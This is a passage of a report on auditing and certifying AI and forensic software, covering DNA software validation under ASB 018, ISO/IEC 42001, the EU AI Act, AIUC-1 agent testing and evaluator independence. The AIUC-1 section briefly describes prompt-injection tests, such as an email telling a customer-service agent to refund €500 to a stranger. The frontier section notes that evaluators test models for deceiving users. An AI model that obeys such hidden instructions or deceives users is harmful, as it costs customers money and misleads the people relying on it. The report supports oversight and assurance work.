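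The researchers first extracted every sentence in ASB 018 that states what a laboratory "shall" do. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the least demanding reading. For example, the standard requires "sufficient" studies of the variability in DNA testing, and they accepted any test that used at least two samples and captured one source of variability. They then looked in each of the five reports for a passage that met each requirement, and all five passed.

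Next they worked out the standard's goals from its text and an accompanying factsheet, because the board had not listed them. They compared those goals with the reports at five stages of an audit, from choosing its scope to communicating the results, and found shortcomings at every stage. Finally, they reread the standard to see how its wording had allowed these shortcomings.

Some key concepts have no definition. Under ASB 018, validation means checking that a system consistently meets its "predetermined specifications", but the laboratory does not have to write any specifications down. It must also investigate "limitations", but the standard does not define the term or require the laboratory to list those it finds. The laboratories therefore described ratios as "high", "close" or "intuitive" and errors as "not unexpected", and none called an error unacceptable.

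Definitions and requirements also don't match. The definition of a realistic test sample mentions contributors who share genetic variants, as relatives do, but the requirement names only three characteristics, and shared variants are not among them. Mixtures from relatives are common in casework and more likely to implicate an innocent person. Colorado and Maryland tested such mixtures specifically. Palm Beach and New York reported only that the amount of sharing in their samples varied, which would be true of almost any set of mixtures.

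Another fault is that the standard lets laboratories meet its requirements separately, although the risks depend on one another. A laboratory may measure the software's error rates using the true number of contributors, then vary that number in a separate experiment and note only whether the ratio rises or falls. Neither experiment measures how often the software is wrong when an analyst miscounts the contributors. Palm Beach and Maryland used the true number to measure sensitivity and specificity. In 2021, New York used its analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Some of the software's false negatives occurred in those mixtures. The New York laboratory also argued that a trained analyst would notice certain wrong results and rerun the software, but it did not test whether analysts do.

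Individual requirements are also vaguely worded. A laboratory can "address" precision with very little work. Maryland used a single four-person sample, while New York used eight samples in 2021. In all five audits, the laboratories checked accuracy only on DNA from one person, the easiest case, although the standard also treats simple two-person mixtures as suitable. The standard often does not specify who must do the work, either. The Colorado report opens with a memo stating that the software's developer, ESR, had submitted the summary and data, so ESR may have conducted some or all of an audit of its own product.

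### Maryland, 2024

Of the five reports, only Maryland's claims to comply with ASB 018. The State Police laboratory tested STRmix version 2.9.1. The highest rate it found for false positives, which point towards somebody who did not contribute to the sample, was 1.3%. The highest for false negatives, which point away from somebody who did, was 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected".

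That satisfied the requirement to address sensitivity and specificity, because the laboratory had measured both. But the laboratory had not said beforehand what results it expected, so no result could have counted as a failure. It also did not consider that a prosecutor and a defence lawyer might disagree about acceptable error rates. Like the other four reports, Maryland's does not use the errors to rule out any type of DNA sample.

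If the laboratory had decided in advance to accept at most 5% false negatives for any type of sample, a rate of 16% for one type would have forced it to stop using the software on that type or explain why the limit was wrong. A judge could then have checked the sample in a given case against a list of the types the software could be used on. Now the judge can learn that the laboratory complied with a national standard, but not where the software stops being reliable.

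Because Jin and colleagues deliberately chose the lenient reading of ASB 018, their study shows what its words permit but not what a strict accreditation inspector would accept. Five reports on one program are also a small sample when about a hundred probably exist. Two of the researchers are DNA experts who often testify in cases involving such software. But the team quotes the clauses and reports at length, so other experts can check whether a stricter reading is possible.

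Three of the reports predate the standard and a fourth does not mention it, yet all four could comply. Jin and colleagues therefore ask whether ASB 018 was meant to improve laboratories' practice or to legitimise it. The AAFS Standards Board only advises laboratories to review their earlier studies. In the comments on the draft that the AAFS Standards Board (2018) published, one person objected that it did not go far enough because it would not apply retroactively.

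The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists the state's crime laboratory in Austin as only partly following ASB 018 from October 2023. The laboratory had to make a change to address a provision in the annex's section on documentation, and it reached full implementation in May 2025.

### What auditors need

The studies support eight needs, though not equally well.

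- Agreed criteria and thresholds. One auditor from a campaign group, worried by the spread of the word "audit" into policy, asked Ojewale and colleagues: "What are we auditing for?" Others found existing checklists too general, or too focused on fairness to help with privacy or explainability. The DNA laboratories had a detailed standard and still did not set a threshold.
- Access. In the 2022 survey, no in-house auditor lacked the necessary data or technical access, but 58% of paid outside auditors and 50% of auditors with no contract did. Each group had at most 16 members, so only the large contrast means much. Access can also disappear, as when Reddit and Twitter began charging for data that auditors had relied on.
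- Tools. Besides help with cleaning data, auditors want methods they can trust. The most popular AI-specific analysis tool on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Critics argue that people easily misuse it and that it may be unsuitable for judging whether a decision was fair.
- Competence. Verma and colleagues expect auditors to understand statistics, software, law, business processes and effects on society, which few people can do alone. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an audit firm, worried that some technically able colleagues would not notice when a client had narrowed an audit to get a good result.
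- Independent pay. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point to other industries where being chosen or paid by the audited company compromised auditors. O'Neil said she could not insist on publishing results because clients would not hire her. The evidence here comes mostly from interviews and comparisons, and nobody in these studies measured how payment changes an AI auditor's findings.
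- Legal protection. Journalists told both groups of researchers that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still weighed on their work, despite the 2020 ruling in the lawsuit that Sandvig joined. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. Companies have legal fears as well, and several interviewees said lawyers had discouraged audits because a company that finds discrimination can no longer claim ignorance.
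- A common report format. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Ojewale and colleagues found no public registry of audit reports. Even the published DNA reports often omit details a reader would need, such as the proportions of each person's DNA in the test mixtures.
- Consequences for bad findings. This was the most common unmet need in 2022. Of 43 auditors, 28 could not get a commitment to fix problems within a set time, and 23 could not require changes before a system went into use. Four in five had recommended changes that the client never made.

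In an audit of Dutch student grants, the auditors had access and their findings had consequences. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used a simple formula based on students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home to choose whom to check for fraud. DUO gave outside auditors the data and documents, and they found that the formula indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. According to Verma and colleagues, the government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

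### Where practitioners disagree

Almost everyone in the 2022 survey wanted the law to require audits, 53% only for high-stakes systems and 42% for all AI systems. Respondents were also divided over what companies should publish, with 42% wanting the full code, methods and results and 39% only the main figures.

They were much less keen on licensing auditors. Seventy-five respondents ranked formal accreditation last among their priorities for regulation. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended considering it anyway, and others have since proposed bodies to oversee auditors. The main worry is that accreditation would shut out the journalists and community groups who have exposed some of the worst systems. A rule could avoid this by requiring accreditation only for audits that the law requires, while leaving anyone free to test a system from outside.

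Auditors also differ on how much access they need. Most respondents rejected the idea that a bias audit can concentrate on outcomes and ignore the code. Only about a third of in-house auditors and those with no contract rejected it, though these groups were very small. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access "can actually be a trap", because the company decides what to show, and preferred to study the outputs that affect people. That approach suits a journalist looking for evidence of harm, but it would not have worked for the DNA software, because defence experts need the laboratory's own test data to find out how often the software fails.

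The hardest disagreement is over how prescriptive a standard should be. In the survey, 47% wanted the law to define exactly what an audit involves, and 53% wanted it to provide only standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that a loose requirement would attract dishonest firms selling easy audits. O'Neil feared that a legal definition would be too narrow. Both had a point, since New York prescribed a calculation so narrow that it can miss important disparities, while ASB 018 is so loose that a laboratory can comply without deciding what counts as failure.

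An employee of a large technology company suggested splitting guidance into three levels. "Must" would be a legal minimum in non-technical language, "should" would give precise and feasible ways to meet it, and "could" would describe best practice for ambitious companies. The forensic working group SWGDAM has drafted something similar for DNA software, the *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, which contains both minimum requirements and best-practice guidelines.

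The split helps only if the minimum has some substance. Ojewale and colleagues want standards that fit the way practitioners work, but Jin and colleagues warn that a standard can fit existing practice so well that it changes nothing. Jin and colleagues would prescribe the steps of an audit and who must take them, and let the laboratory set the numbers. Under such a rule, a DNA laboratory would have to state which samples it expects to handle and what error rates it will accept, test the software with its own analysts' estimates, and then list the samples on which it will not use the software.

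This is the most convincing proposal, because it removes the excuse that one threshold cannot suit every laboratory. But a laboratory could still choose a lenient threshold, much as Facebook chose its own benchmarks under the Digital Services Act. Jin and colleagues would therefore involve defence lawyers and independent scientists in writing the standard. A written limit on false positives would also give defence lawyers something specific to challenge in court, unlike the phrase "as expected".

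## Certification of AI management systems and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

ASB 018 applies to one kind of software, while ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It sets requirements for how the organisation manages AI, and an auditor can check most of them without running a model. AIUC-1, a private certification scheme from 2025, covers individual AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. Its testers attack the agent to see whether it misbehaves. The EU AI Act requires checks of both the company's management and each high-risk product, but usually lets the company do the checks itself.

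### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

A management-system standard describes how an organisation should manage a continuing concern, such as quality (ISO 9001) or information security (ISO/IEC 27001). Managers set a policy, assign responsibilities, identify risks, act on them, check the results and correct what went wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 applies this cycle to AI. An organisation that follows the standard must also audit itself at planned intervals, and its top managers must review the results.

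An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation decides which ones it needs and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it left out the others. Three of the controls would affect the hiring tool's vendor as follows.

- **Impact assessment.** The vendor needs a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It would have to consider, for instance, what happens to qualified applicants whom the tool rejects.
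- **Verification and validation.** The vendor must define and document how it tests its systems, and specify criteria for using those tests.
- **Data provenance.** The vendor needs a process for recording where its data came from and what has happened to the data since.

None of these controls contains a number. An auditor can object if the vendor has no criteria for its tests or ignores the ones it has, but the auditor has little basis for objecting to lenient criteria. The DNA laboratories were in much the same position under ASB 018.

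### How a certified company can have a bad model

Suppose the vendor's written procedure allows it to release a new version only if the pass rate for women is at least 0.70 times the rate for men. In testing, the latest version passes 500 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.72, and a manager signs the release. The certification auditor asks for the procedure, the test report and the signature, and finds nothing to object to. An employer that applies the four-fifths rule would reject the same version.

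Suppose a later version scores 0.60, and the vendor's staff discover this only after release. They record the failure, trace it to the training data and schedule a replacement in four months. If their procedure lets the tool stay in use until then, the auditor may take the episode as evidence that the management system works, even though applicants have to deal with the faulty version for those four months.

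The auditor may never see the file on a faulty model. If a vendor has 20 models, one of them faulty, and the auditor picks four at random, there is an 80% chance of missing the faulty one. The vendor also proposes the scope of the certificate, which may cover only one division.

The certificate is still useful. Without the standard, the vendor might never have measured the ratio, and a later auditor would have no test reports to examine. But the certificate is not evidence that the tool treats women fairly.

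### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 17021-1 already gave certification bodies general rules for auditing management systems of every kind. In July 2025 ISO (2025) added rules specific to AI in ISO/IEC 42006, after certifiers had been offering certificates against ISO/IEC 42001 for some time. The British standards body BSI explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that a new certification market needs specific competence criteria.

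The rules on impartiality are the most exact. In the final draft, ISO bars a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The certification body also may not act as a client's external data protection officer or conduct the client's internal audits, even if they are called "inspections" or "assessments". It may teach public courses if the content is generic, and it may point out room for improvement during an audit, but it may not recommend specific solutions.

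The draft sets competence rules for choosing the audit team, conducting the audit, and deciding whether to grant the certificate. Auditors' required knowledge includes AI methods and tools, the law on AI, and the client's industry and products. The certifier must consider both the technology, such as image recognition, and its use, such as fraud detection. One person does not need all the skills that Verma and colleagues listed, because a team can pool its knowledge. However, each certifier decides how deep the knowledge must be, so two certifiers could assign people with very different qualifications to the same job.

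ISO also sets rules for how long the audit takes, because certifiers that compete on price have an incentive to make audits too short. The certifier first counts the people involved in developing, running or otherwise handling the client's AI over its life cycle. It converts this number into auditor days, then adjusts the total for other factors. Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many interviews and records an auditor has to get through, but a poor guide to how much harm a system can do, since a firm of 30 people can sell a tool that ranks millions of applicants. The adjustment can compensate for this only if it gives enough weight to the consequences of failure.

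The draft also requires certifiers to have liability insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. The cover is for losses from breaches of organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001, and a note specifies that "this is not product liability". It would therefore not pay applicants whom a certified vendor's tool had wrongly rejected.

### The chain behind a certificate

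ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A certificate depends on three links.

1. An **accreditation body** examines the certification body's competence, staff and procedures, and watches some of its audits. The main ones for AI management systems include ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands.
2. The **certification body** audits the company and decides whether to certify it. The person who takes that decision cannot have worked on the audit.
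3. The **certified company** has to keep its management system in order. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and repeats the full assessment every three years.

ANAB accredited the American firm Schellman, which can therefore certify software vendors. In announcing its work on AIUC-1, Schellman describes itself as the first body ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI is accredited by ANAB, UKAS and RvA, according to its page on *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Unaccredited firms can also issue certificates, so buyers should look for the accreditation body's mark.

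Through this chain, ISO/IEC 42001 has an outside body that can suspend or withdraw a bad auditor's recognition, which New York's bias audits and the DSA audits both lack. But the company pays its certifier, and the certifier pays its accreditor. The accreditor inspects the certifier's work but does not repeat it for every client. The public usually sees only the certificate, because the audit report belongs to the client. The certificate has a single grade, unlike the four AI Assurance Levels proposed for frontier companies, so readers cannot tell whether a company barely passed.

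### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must undergo a conformity assessment before its provider puts it on the EU market. This is a check of whether the system itself meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For some systems, the assessment requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task.

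| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, and most other uses the Act lists as high-risk | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems otherwise | A notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Normally the notified body that assesses the product |

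(For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.)

A hiring tool therefore needs an independent auditor in New York but not in the EU, although EU law imposes far more requirements on it. In the EU, the tool's provider follows a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool complies, and checks that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. This is a first-party audit by ISO's definitions, even though the CE mark looks the same as one that follows an outside assessment.

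When a notified body is involved, it examines the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. It can get access to the training and test data, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can demand access to the model and its parameters only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. The certificate lasts at most four years for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and five for AI in regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that a learning system makes within limits the provider set in advance do not count as substantial.

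The EU's lawmakers explained the reliance on self-assessment partly by pointing out that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety. Requiring outside certificates for every hiring tool and exam grader, when there was little agreement on how to audit them, could have led to long queues or lax approvals. National authorities can still demand providers' documentation and impose fines. But applicants and employers have no independent report to read beforehand, and authorities have to decide which of thousands of declarations to question.

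### The missing standards and the postponement

The EU AI Act states some requirements in general terms, such as "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these terms into specifications engineers can apply. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

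In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025. That month the two bodies also shortened their procedures for the most delayed drafts, hoping to have them ready by the end of 2026.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is not enough to show that a product complies with the AI Act. The Act sets requirements for each product to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An organisation that applies ISO/IEC 42001 also considers risks to its own objectives, and it can adapt many of the controls to its needs. A certified company may therefore have done some of the paperwork already, but its hiring tool, for example, is not presumed to comply with the Act.

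Without standards, providers would have had to guess what the law required. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and guidance. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, sets fixed dates instead. The duties for the listed high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027 rather than in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028 rather than in August 2027.

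If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them. Providers of hiring tools would still assess themselves, with only the Act's general wording as criteria. Providers of biometric systems could no longer assess themselves and would have to hire a notified body, which would also have only that wording to work from. Even if the standards arrive on time, they may leave important choices open. The same standards have to cover both exam grading and border control, so they will probably explain how to choose and justify an error rate but seldom specify the rate.

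### The UK's plan for third-party auditors

The British government worried instead that buyers could not distinguish good auditors from bad ones. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and estimates that they added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecasts that this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, and the forecast comes from a department that wanted to promote the industry. Independent assessors are only a small part of this market, which also includes companies that check their own systems.

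The roadmap describes four problems. Buyers cannot judge the quality of an assessment. Assessors have trouble finding people with the right mix of skills. They often don't get the information they need, because developers worry about security and trade secrets. There is too little research into new assurance methods. All four resemble the needs that auditors described to Costanza-Chock, Ojewale and their colleagues.

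To raise quality, the department considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance methods, and accrediting the firms that provide assurance. It preferred to start with professionals, because a professional body can examine a person's knowledge and hold them to a code of ethics even while methods are still changing. Certifying a method or accrediting a firm requires an agreed standard, but the department thought too few AI assurance standards were mature enough.

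This order is sensible for a young field, but a well-trained auditor with no agreed criteria still has to accept the client's benchmarks or invent new ones, as in the audits of YouTube and Facebook. Accreditation is also already feasible in one part of the market, since UKAS can accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. The roadmap's order makes most sense for the other parts, such as bias testing and red-teaming, which have no comparable standard for auditors.

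The department planned a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and terms for access to information. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026. These measures prepare for a profession, but neither the code nor the fund would require anyone to use a certified auditor. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so its successor must decide how much of the plan to carry out.

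### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to companies that use agents, but it contains no test of what an agent does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, wrote the AIUC-1 standard to provide such a test. AIUC-1 has about 50 requirements in six areas. The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025).

| Area | Example of a requirement |
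|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another customer |
| Security | Stop the agent from taking actions nobody authorised |
| Safety | Have outsiders test whether the agent produces harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | Have outsiders test whether the agent makes things up or misuses its tools |
| Accountability | Name a person who approves changes to the system, and keep the evidence |
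| Society | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons |

Which requirements apply to an agent depends on what it can do, so one that only writes text faces fewer than one that can also run code, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author is one of the experts advising on the standard. The newsletter is otherwise enthusiastic but calls the safety area "incredibly opaque and subjective".

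*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification procedure, which usually takes four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC then reviews the policies, documents and safeguards, and works with the company to fix any gaps. Next, it tests the agent with attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a tester might send a customer-service agent an email ordering it to refund €500 to a stranger, and record whether the agent pays. Other tests try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or use a tool it should not use. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence on policies and controls.

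An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months, with new tests every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by the customer-service company Fin. Quarterly testing suits agents better than the yearly visits under ISO/IEC 42001, since a company can replace the underlying model at any time. But if the company changes the model the day after a test, the new version may run for almost three months before anyone outside the company tests it. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. This answers the complaint by Manheim and colleagues that fixed standards go out of date, but two certificates from the same year may rest on different requirements.

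### What the tests establish

One requirement, reproduced at myctrl.tools under the title *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, obliges a company to have experts evaluate the agent's invented answers at least every three months. As evidence, the company needs a report covering the types of risk, methods, findings and schedule for repairs. The requirement doesn't specify how often an agent may invent an answer. As with many of ForHumanity's criteria, a company meets it by having the required work done and documented.

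AIUC appears to apply some standard to the results of its own tests. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1* summarises a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of Schellman, in which the pitch is that an agent either passes thousands of attacks or does not. The accounting firm KPMG was more specific, telling CFO Dive that its certified document tool, aIQ Capture, underwent more than 900 tests, which revealed no "critical or major" vulnerabilities. To judge this result, a reader would need to know what counts as major and how many minor vulnerabilities the tests found.

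Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. Suppose an agent fails none of 900 tests, and the tests are a random sample of the situations it will face. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)⁹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.33%. The tests can therefore rule out failure rates above 0.33% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day and fails on 0.1% of them would fail about ten times a day, yet it would have a 41% chance of passing all 900 tests. The assumption of random sampling is also generous, because real attackers look for methods that the testers missed.

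The tests also apply only to the agent the company submitted. Zeltser, who works in cybersecurity, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data it includes. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

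### Who writes, sells and insures

AIUC's business model draws on the history of insurance. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune that Benjamin Franklin set up a mutual fire insurer in response to house fires, and that insurers later helped develop safety tests for electrical appliances and cars. Companies that insure AI agents would likewise have a reason to learn which agents are safe. In February 2026 AIUC issued its first policy, to the voice software company ElevenLabs. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from invented answers, and traditional insurers back it.

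Many of those involved in the scheme stand to earn from it.

| Party | Role | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates | Revenue from certification and from insurance for the same agents |
| Schellman and BSI | Audit policies and controls | Audit fees, and clients for their ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
| AICPA, the US accountants' institute | Offers AIUC-1 together with SOC 2 | New work for its members |
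| Technical contributors such as Google Cloud and Cisco | Help develop the requirements | Sales of AI and security products |
| Certified companies | Choose the agent and the auditor, and pay | Contracts with cautious customers |

The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributes to AIUC-1, also lists Stanford, MIT and the non-profit MITRE as contributors, so not everyone who works on the standard sells AI products. Still, Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, as an investor in AIUC, and Anthropic sells models that companies use to build agents.

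AIUC helps a company repair its safeguards, tests the repaired agent and then issues the certificate. ISO would not let a certifier under ISO/IEC 42006 combine these roles. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), warns in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls under review. Sigman, a manager at Schellman, describes AIUC as doing something close to this. Using a separate auditor only partly limits the problem, because AIUC still performs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, according to Schellman's announcement. AIUC also approves its own auditors, so no accreditation body oversees it.

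Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if a certified agent causes losses. That reply is stronger the more of the loss AIUC itself bears. In a hypothetical case, AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying and insuring a weak agent, and the weakness adds $200,000 to the expected claims. AIUC breaks even if it pays a quarter of the added claims, but gains $30,000 by passing the agent if it pays a tenth and other insurers pay the rest. Those insurers could prevent this by checking the tests themselves or by making AIUC bear a larger share.

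Insurance also gives nobody a reason to worry about harm the policy doesn't cover. An agent that treats job applicants unfairly without anyone noticing may never cause a claim. Kvist's own comparison with car crash testing suggests a better arrangement. Toyota crash-tests its own cars, since US law lets carmakers certify their own compliance with safety rules, although Kvist told Fortune, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the results. Carmakers do not pay it for a certificate or choose which car it tests. An AI equivalent would subscribe to agents like any other customer and publish its results, whether or not the vendor agreed.

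### The pairing with SOC 2

SOC 2 is the examination that American companies most often request from a cloud or software supplier. A licensed accountant checks the supplier's controls against criteria for security and, if the supplier chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The accountant gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. The criteria concern information systems in general, so a supplier can get a clean report even if its agent follows instructions in a stranger's email, as long as the controls in the report operate as described.

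On 19 October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai describes it as SOC 2 examinations paired with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly tests.

SOC 2 and the AIUC-1 tests are more useful to a buyer together than alone. SOC 2 covers who can log in to the supplier's systems and how the supplier handles changes and incidents, while the AIUC-1 tests cover what the agent does under attack. The accountants must follow independence rules, can lose their licences and have their work reviewed by other firms. These safeguards apply to the accountant's opinion but do not remove AIUC's interest in the result of its own tests, so buyers should check which conclusions the accountant has signed.

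SOC 2 also has problems that AIUC-1 may inherit. Zeltser writes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of a "fast and easy" examination have threatened SOC 2's credibility. AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and has published a draft for comment until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). AICPA wants its members to take up AI work. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a report by AICPA and its Canadian counterpart that presents AI assurance as a business opportunity for accountants.

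### Management certificates or product tests

Davis and colleagues adopted the aerospace rule that evidence should come from the same level as the requirement. By that rule, a buyer who wants to know whether an agent will leak customer data needs a test of the agent, which policies cannot replace. A successful attack is also hard to dispute, whereas good writing can make a poor risk assessment look thorough.

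Management certificates are better evidence than tests about things that outsiders cannot observe in an agent's answers, such as where the training data came from, whether anyone reads complaints, and who can stop a release. A buyer who expects to use a vendor's products for years also has to consider future versions, which nobody can test yet. The vendor's procedure for approving changes is almost the only evidence available about those versions.

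AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 differ less in practice than their promoters suggest. Zeltser notes that companies can meet some of AIUC-1's safety and society requirements with documents alone, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to plan and document their tests. Sigman recommends getting both certificates, but Schellman sells audits for both. A small company with one agent would probably learn more by spending the money on a second, independent round of test attacks. A company with fifty models has a stronger case for the management certificate, because no outsider will test all fifty in depth.

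The AI Act's notified-body route is the best design of those described here. The same outside body examines both the company's quality management and the particular product, and must run its own tests if the company's are inadequate. Among the uses on the Act's list, though, only biometric systems ever need it. For everything else, a cheaper improvement would be for certifiers to require companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001 to publish their test criteria and results for each product in the certificate's scope. These companies already have to record both. An employer would then see that the hiring vendor required a ratio of at least 0.70 and achieved 0.72, and could decide whether that was good enough.

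## Proposed standards for auditing frontier AI companies, 2025 to 2026

An AIUC-1 certificate covers one agent, which usually runs on a general-purpose model that another company trained. Tests of the agent may not reveal a dangerous fault in that model or the theft of a copy. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that an audit of a company that builds on another's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined the model. They propose audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, and want auditors to judge each company as a whole.

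### Outside testing at the end of 2025

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had the same access to frontier models as any customer. A few received a model early, but even they rarely got more than black-box access. Evaluators mostly measured what a model could do and, increasingly, what it tended to do, such as deceive users. They seldom examined how the company made decisions about safety. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies frequently updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. Some system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, did not name the evaluators.

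The developers treated outside testing as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier companies. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders may help confirm the results "where appropriate".

In this testing, the British and American governments' AI institutes found safety problems before release, and the developers fixed them. But the companies decided whether to take part. As late as November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) described independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a small group of companies, some of which gave evaluators very little time.

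### AEF-1 and the evaluator's independence

Evaluators made the first attempt to standardise the terms of this work. *AI Evaluator Forum*, from the San Francisco non-profit research lab Transluce, announces a new network of evaluation organisations and a new standard. The speakers' organisations included RAND, a research institute, and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The standard, AEF-1, is titled "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". It runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete, and its main conditions cover five matters.

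- **Control.** Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider", the company whose system is under evaluation, did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Payment.** The evaluator's pay may not depend on the results.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose them clearly. They include financial dependence, a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor.
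- **Method.** The evaluator chooses what to measure, how to bring out the behaviour in question, and what counts as success or failure.
- **Reporting.** The report identifies the evaluator, the scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication.

AEF-1 contains rules for evaluators, not requirements for AI systems. It would let a reader see, for example, that a company had refused access to a model's internals. But a poor test carried out under good conditions could still comply, because the evaluator sets the criteria.

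In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that even the rules on independence have many loopholes. The checklist question about employment covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman also found that a contributor to a METR report assessing OpenAI was a former OpenAI employee whose recent job did not appear in the report's checklist. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

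The rule on control has a similar gap, because it covers only the company under evaluation. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire has to disclose it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The American heart associations that write treatment guidelines have a stricter rule that lets a panel member with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote.

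Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so readers of the assessment could learn about them. From a disclosure, readers learn of a possible bias but not how much to discount the findings. The forum could fix both gaps with a few sentences on recent jobs, job offers and competitors. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may judge a company leniently so that it will invite them back. This is much harder to address, because disclosure cannot remove that incentive while the company decides whom to invite.

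### What AVERI would audit

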